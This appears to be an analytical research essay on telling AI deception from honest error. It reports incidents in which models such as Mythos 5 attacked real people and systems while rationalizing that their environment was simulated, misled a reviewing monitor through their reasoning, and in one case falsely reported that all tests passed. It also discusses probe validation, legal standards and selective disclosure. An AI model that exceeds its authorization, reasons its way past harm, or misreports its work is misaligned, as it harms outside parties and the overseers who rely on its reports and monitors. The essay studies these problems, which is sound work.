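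Even taken at face value, an elevated "probably" suggests doubt rather than disbelief. A model that thinks a simulation is likely and writes as if it were certain has overstated its confidence, but it hasn't knowingly said something false.

Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalization in 2,430 follow-up answers that called the model's actions harmless and its environment simulated. It counted a signal only if it recurred in at least three of five NLA samples, and 103 answers (4%) met that threshold. The NLA descriptions of these answers included phrases about building a justification for continuing. Anthropic notes that the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so these descriptions may accurately summarize the text rather than indicate a hidden motive.

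### The evidence in the models' favor

Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest or misleading in its reasoning, no attempt to conceal evidence, and no goal beyond the assigned task. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 later runs of a simulated version of the exercise, but its reasoning in those runs never expressed a belief that both the infrastructure and the people were real. A model that objects to harming real people would be expected to show this pattern, and so would a model that always finds a reason to think the people aren't real.

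The case for honest error is stronger for the unreleased research model. After losing contact with its assigned target, it used roughly 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it could reach was real, and decided that this internet was a replica. Some of the evidence supported that conclusion, such as the absence of a well-known public data store and replies that came back implausibly fast.

The interpretation was still biased. A separate copy of the model classified 66% of the same evidence as signs of the real internet, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. But when Anthropic asked the model about this, its answers always acknowledged the bias at least in part, and in 28% of them it revised its conclusion about the environment. When Anthropic gave it a clear way to abandon the task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of losing its target.

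The internal readings were also mostly in this model's favor. Anthropic found a consistent NLA signal of rationalization at one point in the session, when the model had established that its internet access was real and was giving itself reasons to continue. Otherwise, it found no sign in the reasoning that the model was withholding doubts or privately believed its environment was real. However, Anthropic describes no positive control that would show how often its tools catch such doubts, so they could have missed some.

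The most reassuring fact in Anthropic's July account was that the research model, its most recent, stopped once it realized the target was real. The replays made this less reassuring, because the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of those that started from the moment of recognition. It backed off every time when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real. So this model did act on its belief about whether the environment was real, but the realization that led it to stop in the original session may have been partly luck.

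Opus 4.7 made a different kind of error. Its reasoning openly described the target as a real website with real users, so the July explanation that the models mistook real systems for simulations didn't fit it. When asked in replays, it said the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorization 75% of the time, usually reasoning that the organizers had arranged for the company to take part.

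Its behavior followed this belief about permission. In unedited replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. A registration record showing an established business made almost no difference. A banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, most of it harmless reading, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. Even without any reading of the activations, these results are good evidence that the model sincerely believed it was authorized.

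But the belief was careless. The model's reasoning included the question of who owned the system or had authorized the attack in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic gave it three explanations of what the system was, it assigned an average probability of 25% to the company having nothing to do with the exercise. It also conceded that its actions were not permitted every time Anthropic asked who exactly had granted permission, but this result deserves less weight because the question suggested the answer.

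### A monitor that read the same reasoning

The reasoning of Mythos 5 misled Anthropic's offline monitor as well as the July account. The monitor is a Claude model that reviews other models' sessions after the fact and flags dangerous conduct. When Anthropic ran it on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions. The reasoning described the environment as simulated, so the monitor classed the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the user's messages, the commands and their results, it flagged about 50%.

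The monitor did much better on Opus 4.7, flagging about half of the actions during the attack with the reasoning included. Opus 4.7 had written plainly that its target was real. This kind of monitor is therefore more useful when the model acknowledges the problem in its reasoning than when it argues the problem away. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behavior in its tests.

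For a dispute about deception, this suggests running any automated review both with and without the model's reasoning. If the results differ greatly, the innocent verdict depends on accepting the model's description of its own situation, though that description may still be honest. Removing the reasoning can also hide a problem. The monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if the model had not noticed the harm it caused and written about it, possibly because the rest of the transcript did not make the harm clear.

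### The same model in another incident

The UK institute finished its own investigation in October. It had deliberately given the models internet access in its tests, so a misconfiguration could not explain what they did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of the institute's 43 runs. In the worst of these, it targeted an open-source maintainer who had no connection to the exercise.

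Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run from the summary of earlier work that the model relied on in long sessions. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real. With about four of these, the model, when asked, said more often than not that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

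Where the information appeared may explain why this differs from Anthropic's replays, in which one unambiguous line was enough. Anthropic put its line in the most recent output, while the institute put its edits in a summary of the past. Anthropic's own reminders also lost much of their effect within three turns.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often Mythos 5 used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 often inferred from it that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise. A human who uses such assistants would have the same file, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones. All of them favored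 the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would sometimes have favored the opposite conclusion.

The researchers call this motivated reasoning. Their evidence is the model's reasoning, answers and actions. They did not examine its activations, and they acknowledge that they cannot independently verify the reasoning or the answers. Their replays were simulated, as Anthropic's were, so a model that said it was in a simulation during a replay was right. They still recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

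### Where the belief came from

If Mythos 5 was too ready to believe it was in a simulation, its training may be the reason. Anthropic found no single cause, but it found that in about 0.025% of the model's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website or application it was using was simulated. The model was right that these were simulations. Anthropic suggests that because so many training environments are simulations, its models may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

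Anthropic also found that one of its own decisions had probably made matters worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task. It released the version without them, which its employees had found much more usable, and now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a copy trained with a wider set of such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, against about 4.1 for the released model.

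The false belief in a simulation was therefore at least partly a product of training, like the billing agent's possible habit of sincerely reporting success. An internal reading that confirmed the belief was present would not have shown that training contributed to it.

### METR's investigation

In July, Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By September, it had signed an agreement for an investigation of its incidents. The investigation would initially last eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who could share confidential information. The UK institute is also giving METR the transcripts of its own incident. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

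METR does not appear to have published findings on the incidents by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on October 20, assessed a different document, Anthropic's internal risk report from August, and used no other source. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions.

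Anthropic has released a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 session, so anyone can check Anthropic's interpretation of the model's reasoning. Repeating the NLA and T-lens results, however, requires the model's activations.

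## Whether evidence of honest error should meet the same standard as evidence of deception

Anthropic's activation tools found possible signs that Mythos 5 privately doubted its surroundings were simulated, and the company treated them as only weak evidence against the model. Few people would object to such caution about an accusation, but a developer may see less need for it when the readings favor its model. Lawyers have argued for decades that when humans take lie detector tests, evidence of innocence should meet a lower standard than evidence of guilt.

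"Standard" can mean the validation a probe needs before anyone cites it, how a developer reports the result, or the burden and level of proof, meaning who has to convince whom and how sure the person deciding has to be. Evidence of honest error and evidence of deception could be held to the same standard in some of these senses and to different standards in others.

Evidence of honest error should be validated as strictly as evidence of deception, but a probe can pass for one purpose and fail for the other. Suppose probe A fires on 40% of lies and 0.1% of honest errors. When it fires, it multiplies the odds of a lie by 400. When it doesn't, a 50% probability of a lie drops only to about 38%. Probe B fires on 99% of lies and 40% of honest errors. When it fires, a 50% probability of a lie rises only to 71%, but when it doesn't, the probability drops to under 2%. Nobody should cite A to clear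 a model or B to accuse one. Validating a probe for catching lies means testing it on known lies and known honest errors, so a developer that has done this already has both rates and little excuse for leaving them out of a defense based on honest error.

Reporting both kinds of result to the same standard takes almost no extra work. A developer that announced it had caught its model lying would have to give the probe's score, the threshold and the false alarm rate to be taken seriously. When the probe doesn't fire, the developer can give the score, the threshold and the miss rate. It should also word both results with equal caution. If it calls a score of 0.52 against a threshold of 0.50 "a weak signal that needs further study", it should not call a score of 0.48 "no evidence of deception".

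The serious argument for treating the two sides differently concerns the burden and level of proof.

### Why lawyers have argued for a lower bar

In the early 2000s, some neuroscientists began to claim that brain scans could show when a person was lying. Several companies tried to sell the scans to lawyers, but courts did not admit them as evidence. In one early experiment, people in a scanner earned cash if they hid that they held a particular playing card, and brain regions associated with cognition and emotion became more active when they denied having it. Other researchers replied that choosing when to lie takes mental effort, so the scans might have picked up the effort of following instructions. Mind Hacks' *fMRI lie detection and the Wonder Woman problem* (2010) added that lying about a playing card is a poor match for everyday lying. Researchers now make similar criticisms of deception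 probes.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer accepted that the science behind lie-detecting brain scans was weak but thought courts might admit them anyway. Judge Jed Rakoff (2026), in *Fred Schauer*, retells the argument of Schauer's 2010 article *Can Bad Science Be Good Evidence?* Even without a scan, jurors have to decide whether a witness is lying, and they go by the witness's demeanor, which many studies have found to be a highly unreliable guide. A mediocre scan may still improve on "the nonscience that lurks in the heads of judges and jurors". Schauer wanted a lower bar only for admitting the evidence, and he expected opposing lawyers and experts to attack it vigorously once it was admitted.

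So far the argument would help either side. Rakoff applies it to a prosecution. Scientists working in secret for the FBI developed a new way to trace the anthrax that someone mailed to senators and news organizations in 2001, and Rakoff thinks a court should have heard their evidence, although it had no outside testing or peer review. The high level of proof required in criminal trials tilts the argument toward the accused. According to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Schauer*, the scholar took 60% as a conservative estimate of how accurately a scan detects a lie. He would not convict anyone on that alone, but he thought it could be enough to raise a reasonable doubt about guilt.

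The US Court of Military Appeals had reached a related position in *United States v. Gipson* (1987). The accused, on trial for possessing, transferring and selling LSD, had paid for a polygraph test whose examiner found him truthful. A Navy investigator had also tested him and found him deceptive, and the trial judge excluded both results. Judge Cox, writing for the appeals court, sorted scientific evidence into three levels. Courts accept fingerprints and X-rays without fresh proof of the underlying science, and they can dismiss astrology without a hearing. The polygraph falls in between, so whoever offers a result has to show that the particular examination was sound. The accused was therefore entitled to try to show this, but the court did not hold that the judge should have admitted his test.

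Cox refused to make the polygraph "a one-way street" open only to the defense, since a government witness might pass one too. In marginal cases, though, he thought due process might make the road "a tad wider" for the defense. Under this modest asymmetry, both sides have to lay the same foundation, but the accused gets the benefit of the doubt in close calls.

In *Gipson*, the defense's examiner asked whether the accused had sold drugs to named people on particular dates, while the government's examiner asked whether he had ever possessed or sold drugs aboard the ship. A truth probe on "All tests passed" and a deception probe averaged over a whole session differ similarly in scope. The court would also let an expert testify only about statements the accused made during the examination, and left the factfinder to decide whether that reflected on his testimony at trial. Likewise, a reading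 from a rerun session is evidence about the rerun, and the developer has to argue that it also applies to the original session.

The president responded to *Gipson* in 1991 with Military Rule of Evidence 707, which banned all polygraph evidence from courts-martial. The Supreme Court heard a challenge to the ban in *United States v. Scheffer*, where Justice Clarence Thomas (1998) recounts the facts. Edward Scheffer, an airman who had volunteered as an informant in drug investigations, gave a urine sample and took an Air Force polygraph test before the result came back. The examiner saw no deception when he denied using drugs, but the urine contained methamphetamine. Scheffer testified that he had not knowingly taken any, and the military judge, applying the new rule, refused to let the court-martial hear about the polygraph. Like the developer in the billing case, Scheffer argued that the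 act occurred without the knowledge that would make it an offense.

Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter, thought the ban unconstitutional because it excluded polygraph results no matter how reliable they were, even one more reliable than the urine test the prosecution could use. He cited studies that put the polygraph's accuracy at 85% to 90%, and noted that even the studies its critics relied on put it at 70%. He saw no general rule that expert testimony must reach a particular degree of reliability, since courts in death penalty cases routinely hear predictions of future dangerousness that may be wrong most of the time. He also argued that passing a polygraph is probably more reliable evidence than failing one, because the test more often labels a truthful person a liar than the reverse. He added that an accused person's own word persuades less than a third party's, because the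 accused has an obvious interest in the outcome.

### Why the Supreme Court allowed a total ban

The other eight justices upheld the rule. Thomas gave three reasons for it, and only the first had all eight behind it.

Scientists disagreed about whether the polygraph worked. Some laboratory studies found it about 87% accurate, while critics said field studies put its accuracy near chance. Even the best examinations left doubts, and a court could not tell whether the examiner's conclusion was right in the case before it. The Constitution therefore allowed jurisdictions to set different rules for polygraph evidence, including a complete ban.

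Thomas also wrote that judging credibility is the jury's job, and that an "aura of infallibility" around a polygraph might lead jurors to abandon that job. He added that every test would lead to a side trial about the examiner, the questions and the tricks people use to fool the machine. Three justices joined him on these points. Four others, led by Justice Anthony Kennedy, said that the argument about the jury demeaned jurors. They doubted that a total ban was wise, and noted that the government relied heavily on polygraphs for its own security decisions while telling the Court how inaccurate they were. *Scheffer* settled that a ban is constitutional but did not recommend one.

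The lower court tried to limit its ruling to an accused person who offers a favorable test result after an attack on his credibility. Thomas could see no principled way to confine a constitutional right to that situation. The Court thus considered and rejected a one-sided rule for evidence of innocence.

The worry about reliability is justified for probes, since the measured sensitivity of a single probe has ranged from 5% to 94% depending on what the model was hiding. But a developer can test its probe on known lies by the same model, which a polygraph examiner largely can't do with a human subject. That weakens the argument for excluding probe readings altogether.

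The worry about an aura is harder to dismiss. "We looked inside the model" sounds more conclusive than any log, and few customers know what a layer or a token position is. The side trial would also be a burden. In court it wastes the jury's time, and in the billing dispute the small company would have to hire somebody who understands probe thresholds or give up the point.

### When the party pleading error is a company

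Most of the arguments for the accused depend on features of a criminal trial that a dispute over an AI system does not share.

A person accused of a crime may lose years of liberty, and Risinger observes that the law claims to regard wrong convictions as substantially worse than wrong civil judgments. In the billing case, the developer stands to lose fees, customers or its good name, which are the ordinary stakes of a civil case. An accused person also faces an opponent with far greater means, whereas in the billing case the party pleading error has the laboratory. There is some reason to fear that a lenient standard will come to favor whoever has more power. *A Tale of Two Dauberts* quotes the concern that US courts apply the same reliability test for experts less strictly in criminal trials, especially to the prosecution's evidence.

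Stevens's point in *Scheffer* about control of the test counts against the developer. The government chose the examiner, the equipment and the questions, and Stevens found it incongruous for the government to complain that the accused had not proved the test was sound. A developer trained the model and the probe, picked the layer and the threshold, and keeps the logs. The developer can also repeat the reading as often as it likes, which raises the same suspicion as a polygraph that the defense arranged for itself.

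His argument that favorable results are the more reliable ones fails for most deception probes, because they miss lies more often than they flag honest statements. The argument would hold for a polygraph that flags 90% of liars and 20% of truthful people, since a pass divides the odds of a lie by 8 and a fail multiplies them by only 4.5. Apollo's probe, at the corrected sensitivity of 73.2% and a 1% false alarm rate, multiplies the odds by 73 when it raises an alarm and divides them by less than 4 when it doesn't, so an alarm is far more reliable than the absence of one. Truth probes show the same pattern to a lesser extent. Berger's better probe on Llama 3.1 8B multiplies the odds of a lie by 12 when it scores a statement as false and divides them by about 6 when it scores one as true.

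Schauer's comparison with jurors' guesswork is somewhat weaker here. Someone judging a human witness has little evidence beyond the witness's testimony and demeanor. The billing company has the log of everything the agent did, and anyone with the saved session can ask the model a neutral question about the tests. A weak probe has to add information to these sources, which is harder than improving on an impression of someone's demeanor. Schauer's argument would apply if the logs were gone, or if the customer suspected a lie only because the report sounded evasive.

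Some arguments for the accused still hold. A developer with an interest in the outcome can still have good evidence, and a customer that ignored all readings from the developer might discard decisive information. Banning such evidence would also give developers less reason to build better probes. False findings of deception harm others besides the developer, because an agent that overlooks failures in long output needs a different fix from one that conceals them. Training the careless agent harder on honesty would not stop it from overlooking failures.

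The burden of showing that a reading is sound should therefore fall on whoever controls the evidence, which is usually the company. If the customer runs an agent with downloadable weights on its own servers, the customer may be the only one with the logs and activations, and the argument for putting the burden on the developer mostly disappears. In the usual case, the sensible rule is *Gipson* without the extra latitude. The developer may offer the reading but has to lay the foundation, and close calls don't automatically go its way. In practice, a reading without a measured miss rate gets a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it doesn't count as evidence for either side.

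### What unequal costs change

There is still a legitimate place for treating the two sides differently, and decision theory shows where it is. Let C1 be the cost of finding deception when the model erred honestly, and C2 the cost of missing a real lie. Let P be the probability that the model lied, after weighing all the evidence. A finding of deception is wrong with probability 1 − P, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × C1. Declining to find deception has an expected cost of P × C2. The finding is the cheaper choice when

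P > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If a false finding and a missed one are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the civil standard of "more likely than not". If a false finding is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

Suppose the customer thinks, from the log alone, that there is a 90% chance the AI lied. The developer then reports that a probe detected no lie, a result with a likelihood ratio of 0.27, which lowers the chance to 71%. The table shows the result for four decisions the customer might have to make, using invented costs.

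| Decision | C1 : C2 | Threshold | At 90%, before the reading | At 71%, after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a person check the agent's other reports | 1 : 4 | 20% | Check | Check |
| Claim compensation for deceit | 1 : 1 | 50% | Claim | Claim |
| Drop the agent for good | 3 : 1 | 75% | Drop | Keep |
| Accuse the agent of lying in public | 19 : 1 | 95% | Don't accuse | Don't accuse |

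The reading has the same effect in every row, but it changes only one decision, because only one threshold lies between 71% and 90%. It matters here only if a false finding is between about 2.4 and 9 times as bad as a missed one. On the same evidence, a customer might sensibly keep the agent, check its other reports and say nothing in public.

The rule also clarifies Schauer's 60%. If it means that a scan flags 60% of lies and clears 60% of true statements, a failed scan multiplies the odds of a lie by 1.5 and a passed scan divides them by 1.5, so the evidence is equally strong in both directions. A failed scan raises a 50% probability of a lie to only 60%, far below a threshold of 91%. A passed scan lowers the probability below that threshold only if the other evidence had put it between 91% and about 94%. Schauer is right that one scan can be too weak to convict and strong enough to acquit,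 but only in cases that were already near the threshold.

Someone who raises the threshold to allow for the harm of a false accusation, and also treats favorable readings as stronger than they are, counts the same concern twice. Suppose the customer starts out 95% sure of a lie and has a threshold of 75%. A ratio of 0.27 leaves an 84% chance of a lie, enough for a finding. If the customer rounds the ratio down to 0.1 out of a sense of fairness, the chance falls to 66%, too low for a finding.

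A developer setting the threshold for evidence will naturally consider how embarrassing a finding of deception would be, but may not consider what other customers lose if a real lie goes undiscovered. Outsiders therefore don't have to accept the developer's threshold.

### Rules for pleas of honest mistake

Some US rules already cover people and companies who say a false statement was an honest mistake, and the rules differ on who bears the burden of proof.

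The federal rules on misconduct in research supported by the Public Health Service, 42 CFR Part 93, cover scientists accused of faking data. The current text, in the eCFR's *Title 42*, requires three things for a finding of misconduct: a significant departure from accepted practice; an intentional, knowing or reckless act; and proof that the allegation is more likely true than not. The institution or the government carries the burden of proof. The accused scientist must prove any affirmative defense but doesn't have to prove honest error. The definition of misconduct excludes honest error, and the factfinder must give "due consideration" to credible evidence of it in deciding whether the institution or the government has proved its case.

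The Office of Research Integrity's nonbinding guidance, *Honest Error* (2025), explains that institutions need not disprove honest error when there is no evidence of it. If there is evidence, they must weigh it, whether or not it came from the accused. Under the research misconduct rules, if the accused claims to have the records behind the disputed research but refuses to hand them over, the refusal counts as evidence of misconduct.

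The guidance recommends asking whether such an error is plausible, whether it is a single occurrence or part of a pattern, and whether most of the errors changed the data to fit the hypothesis. These checks would work equally well on a software agent. The billing agent's developer could search its logs for other misread test results. If 58 of 60 misread results were failures reported as passes, chance oversight could not be the whole explanation, though a sincere bias from training still could be. The guidance also considers whether the accused took reasonable steps to ensure accuracy.

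If a probe accurately shows that a model believed its false claim, that is evidence against a knowing or intentional falsehood. It doesn't rule out recklessness, because a person or a model can sincerely believe a result after failing to check it, or after settling early on a convenient interpretation, as Mythos 5 seems to have done.

Debt collectors face a tougher rule. Under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a collector that demands money a consumer doesn't owe is usually liable even if it didn't know. Section 1692k(c) allows a bona fide error defense, but the collector has to prove, again as more likely than not, that the violation was unintentional, resulted from a genuine error, and happened despite "procedures reasonably adapted to avoid any such error".

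*Owen v. I.C. System, Inc.* shows how much that last condition matters. Judge Frank Hull (2011) explains that Kendra Owen had agreed to pay simple interest on her cat's veterinary bill. The clinic charged her interest on the interest and added a 7% fee she had never agreed to, and a collection company demanded the total of $572.20. Owen did not dispute that the company's errors were unintentional and genuine, but the company still lost. It relied mainly on a form contract, signed four years earlier, that told the clinic to submit only valid debts. The court did not expect collectors to investigate every debt independently, but a brief look at two documents would have revealed these charges. The company had also persuaded the trial court to protect its training materials as trade secrets, and then had no evidence of any training to cite.

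The statute covers debt collectors, not AI developers, but it fits the billing dispute better than the research rules do. The research rules protect an individual whose institution must collect the relevant records at the start of an inquiry. A debt collector, like a developer, is a company that deals with many customers and is often the only party that knows what checks it runs. Under such a rule, the developer's belief reading would help prove that the false report was unintentional, and perhaps that it was a genuine error. The developer would still have to show its procedures, such as a program that checks the agent's claim about the tests against the test output before the report goes out. Blaming a misleading exit code in the customer's script would probably not be enough, because the two failures were as plain in the logged output as the extra interest was on Owen's statement.

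### Deception as a reportable incident in California

If an AI system is found to have deceived someone, a customer may stop relying on its reports, its developer may retrain it or delay a release, and in California the developer may have to tell the state.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include cases where a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The behavior must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in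 damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

The billing agent's report would not qualify, since it misled a customer about two tests and threatened no such disaster. Other cases are less clear. If a model concealed something from its developer during a hacking exercise, the developer could say that the exercise was an evaluation, and critics could reply that it was designed to elicit hacking, not concealment. The law also doesn't define "deceptive techniques". A developer whose reading of the model's internals suggests an honest error might conclude that the model used no deceptive technique and that there is nothing to report.

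Under the decision rule, staying quiet because of a non-detection would usually be a mistake. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from the state's public records law, and a developer can amend a report when it learns more, so a mistaken report does little harm. If missing a real incident is nine times as bad as filing a needless report, the threshold for reporting is a 10% probability of deception. A non-detection with a likelihood ratio of 0.27 lowers a 50% probability of deception to 21%, still well above that threshold. Even a non-detection from the best measured probe, with a ratio of 0.06, would justify staying quiet only if the initial suspicion was moderate.

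The developer's private costs could lead it to a different answer. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), late amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company that expected a report to cost it $5 million in scrutiny and delay, and weighed that against only the maximum penalty, would set its threshold at 83%. The same amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, which would have given outsiders a chance to notice such choices.

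Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reported that the law had not covered a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind it, called the gap a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's November release of its next steps toward mandatory standards. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting in New York and Illinois.

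SB 53 also prohibits developers themselves from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and prohibits the largest developers from misstating how they follow their own safety frameworks. It exempts statements that developers made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances". The Assembly committee lists this exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill.

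The exception concerns the company's honesty, so a reading of the model's activations cannot satisfy it. The exception could still become relevant if a developer publicly cites such a reading, for example by announcing that internal analysis showed its model had not tried to evade monitoring. The announcement might be sincere, but whether it was reasonable would depend on what the developer had done to check the claim. A developer that had never measured how often its probe misses that kind of deception would struggle to show that the announcement was reasonable.

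## What selective disclosure does to favorable readings

The calculations so far assumed that the developer ran one probe on the disputed statement and would have published the result either way. A developer that has run several probes can instead disclose selectively, publishing the readings that help its case and withholding the rest. Even if every published number is accurate, readers will give those numbers too much weight.

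Suppose the billing agent did lie when it wrote "All tests passed," and the developer runs five deception probes on the sentence. Each has the 73.2% sensitivity and 1% false alarm rate of the corrected Apollo probe, and each misses lies independently of the others. All five fire only 0.732^5, or 21%, of the time. In the other 79% of cases at least one probe doesn't fire, and the developer can publish that one. After an honest error, it is practically certain that at least one won't fire. If the developer publishes a single non-detection whenever it has one, then

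likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity^k) / (1 − false alarm rate^k),

where k is the number of probes it ran. With one probe this is the ordinary ratio of 0.27. With five it is 0.79, so a customer who starts at even odds should come down only to 44%, not 21%.

| Probes run | Chance that at least one misses a lie | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a lie, from 50% | Chance of a lie, from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
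| 1 | 27% | 0.27 | 21% | 71% |
| 2 | 46% | 0.46 | 32% | 81% |
| 3 | 61% | 0.61 | 38% | 85% |
| 5 | 79% | 0.79 | 44% | 88% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.96 | 49% | 90% |

The customer reads the same press statement in every row. Better probes hold up under more selection, but not unlimited selection. If each of the five probes caught 94% of lies, the highest rate measured on a model organism, the ratio would be 0.27, no better than a single try with the weaker probe.

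Real probes on the same model tend to miss the same lies, which shrinks the effect. In the earlier example, two probes each miss 54 of 200 known lies, and 40 of those lies are the same. At least one probe misses 54 + 54 − 40 = 68 lies, or 34%, which is closer to the 27% for one probe than to the 47% for two independent ones. If the scores of five probes on lies follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5, at least one probe misses a lie about 59% of the time, about the same as for three independent probes. Overlap weakens the case of a developer that publishes all its readings, but it also limits what a developer can gain by choosing among them.

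### Publishing the best of 27

AI companies have already had the chance to select results in this way on a public leaderboard. Chatbot Arena ranks models using votes from people who compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let some companies test many unreleased variants of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, and 43 counting the leaderboard for image tasks.

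To see how much luck could affect scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine between them. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points, according to the paper's main text. The summary box still has a much larger figure, about 100 points from 10 variants, which appears to be left over from an earlier version.

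Arena, which runs the site, disputed much of this. It replied that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. Its own simulation put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling toward zero as new users voted. It also said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena depends on people trusting its rankings. The identical copies show that two tries can produce different ranks, but two models are too few to show how large the advantage usually is.

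Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes a distinction that also applies to probes. A company that tests ten variants may choose one because it is better, which is what a benchmark is for, or because it got lucky votes. A developer can reasonably build ten probes and keep the one that catches the most known lies, but choosing a probe by its results on the disputed statement is a problem.

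Arena's other defense, that new votes correct lucky scores, doesn't apply to the billing agent. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies may still test several unreleased variants, but a newly released model's score counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The billing agent wrote its sentence only once, so no later data will correct a lucky reading of its activations at that moment.

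Outsiders usually don't know how many variants were tried privately, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many hidden tries a published lead could survive. They use 27 variants as their reference case. In their examples, the best of 27 related variants needs the same statistical correction as the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the variants are.

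Suppose a customer initially thinks a lie and an honest error are equally likely, and will accept the defense only if the chance of a lie falls below 25%. A non-detection from a probe with 94% sensitivity would be enough even if the developer had run as many as six such probes independently and disclosed only that result. If the probes had 73.2% sensitivity, a non-detection would not be enough if the developer had run even two.

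How the overlap is measured also matters. In one family of related models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they compared answers across all questions, but only 0.46 on the score that set the ranking. The lower figure rose to 0.92 under a different assumption about how the questions were sampled, so the gap isn't a general law. Similarly, two probes can agree on 95% of all statements because neither fires on most honest ones, and still miss quite different lies. A developer that says its probes are nearly interchangeable should show how far they overlap on lies. Yang and Chen also use the lowest correlation in a family instead of the average, because a single unusual variant gives selection another chance. A tenth probe that works differently from nine near-copies would do the same.

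### What a developer can choose

Even with a single probe, a developer could try different layers, tokens and thresholds, and each combination would count as another try.

The developer can also choose among reruns. If nobody saved the original activations, it has to run the session again, and it can do so as often as it likes. Berger's better truth probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 16% of lies as true. If the scores varied independently between reruns, ten reruns of a lie would have an 83% chance of producing at least one favorable belief reading. The scores probably vary less than that, since each rerun starts from the same log. Changing the instructions could help the developer more. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe missed nearly all of one model's false denials to free users, so a developer that reran a paying customer's session as a free user's would almost always get the result it wanted.

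Choosing which statement to report on causes a different problem, because customers will take the score for one sentence as a verdict on the whole report. Suppose the agent's report contains three lies, and the developer publishes the truth probe's score for the only one that the probe scored as true. If the developer took just one reading of each sentence, the published score keeps its ordinary value as evidence about that sentence. With Berger's probe and independent errors, at least one of the three lies would score as true 41% of the time.

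Choosing which incidents to report on has the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose customers dispute 40 of the agent's reports in a year, and 20 of them are lies. The developer runs the corrected Apollo probe once on each report. The probe fires on about 15 of the lies and almost none of the honest errors, and the developer publishes the 25 cases in which it didn't fire. The likelihood ratio for each published case is still 0.27, and about five of the 25 are lies, as the earlier calculation predicts. But anyone who sees 25 investigations, all with favorable findings, will think the agent hardly ever lies, when it lied in half of the disputes.

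### When a developer says nothing

In that example, customers could have learned something from the developer's silence about the 15 disputes. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that people should read such silence as bad news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarizes Milgrom's version, which economists call the unraveling argument. The company with the best news discloses it. The audience then knows that the companies still silent don't have the best news, so the company with the second-best news discloses too, and so on down to the worst.

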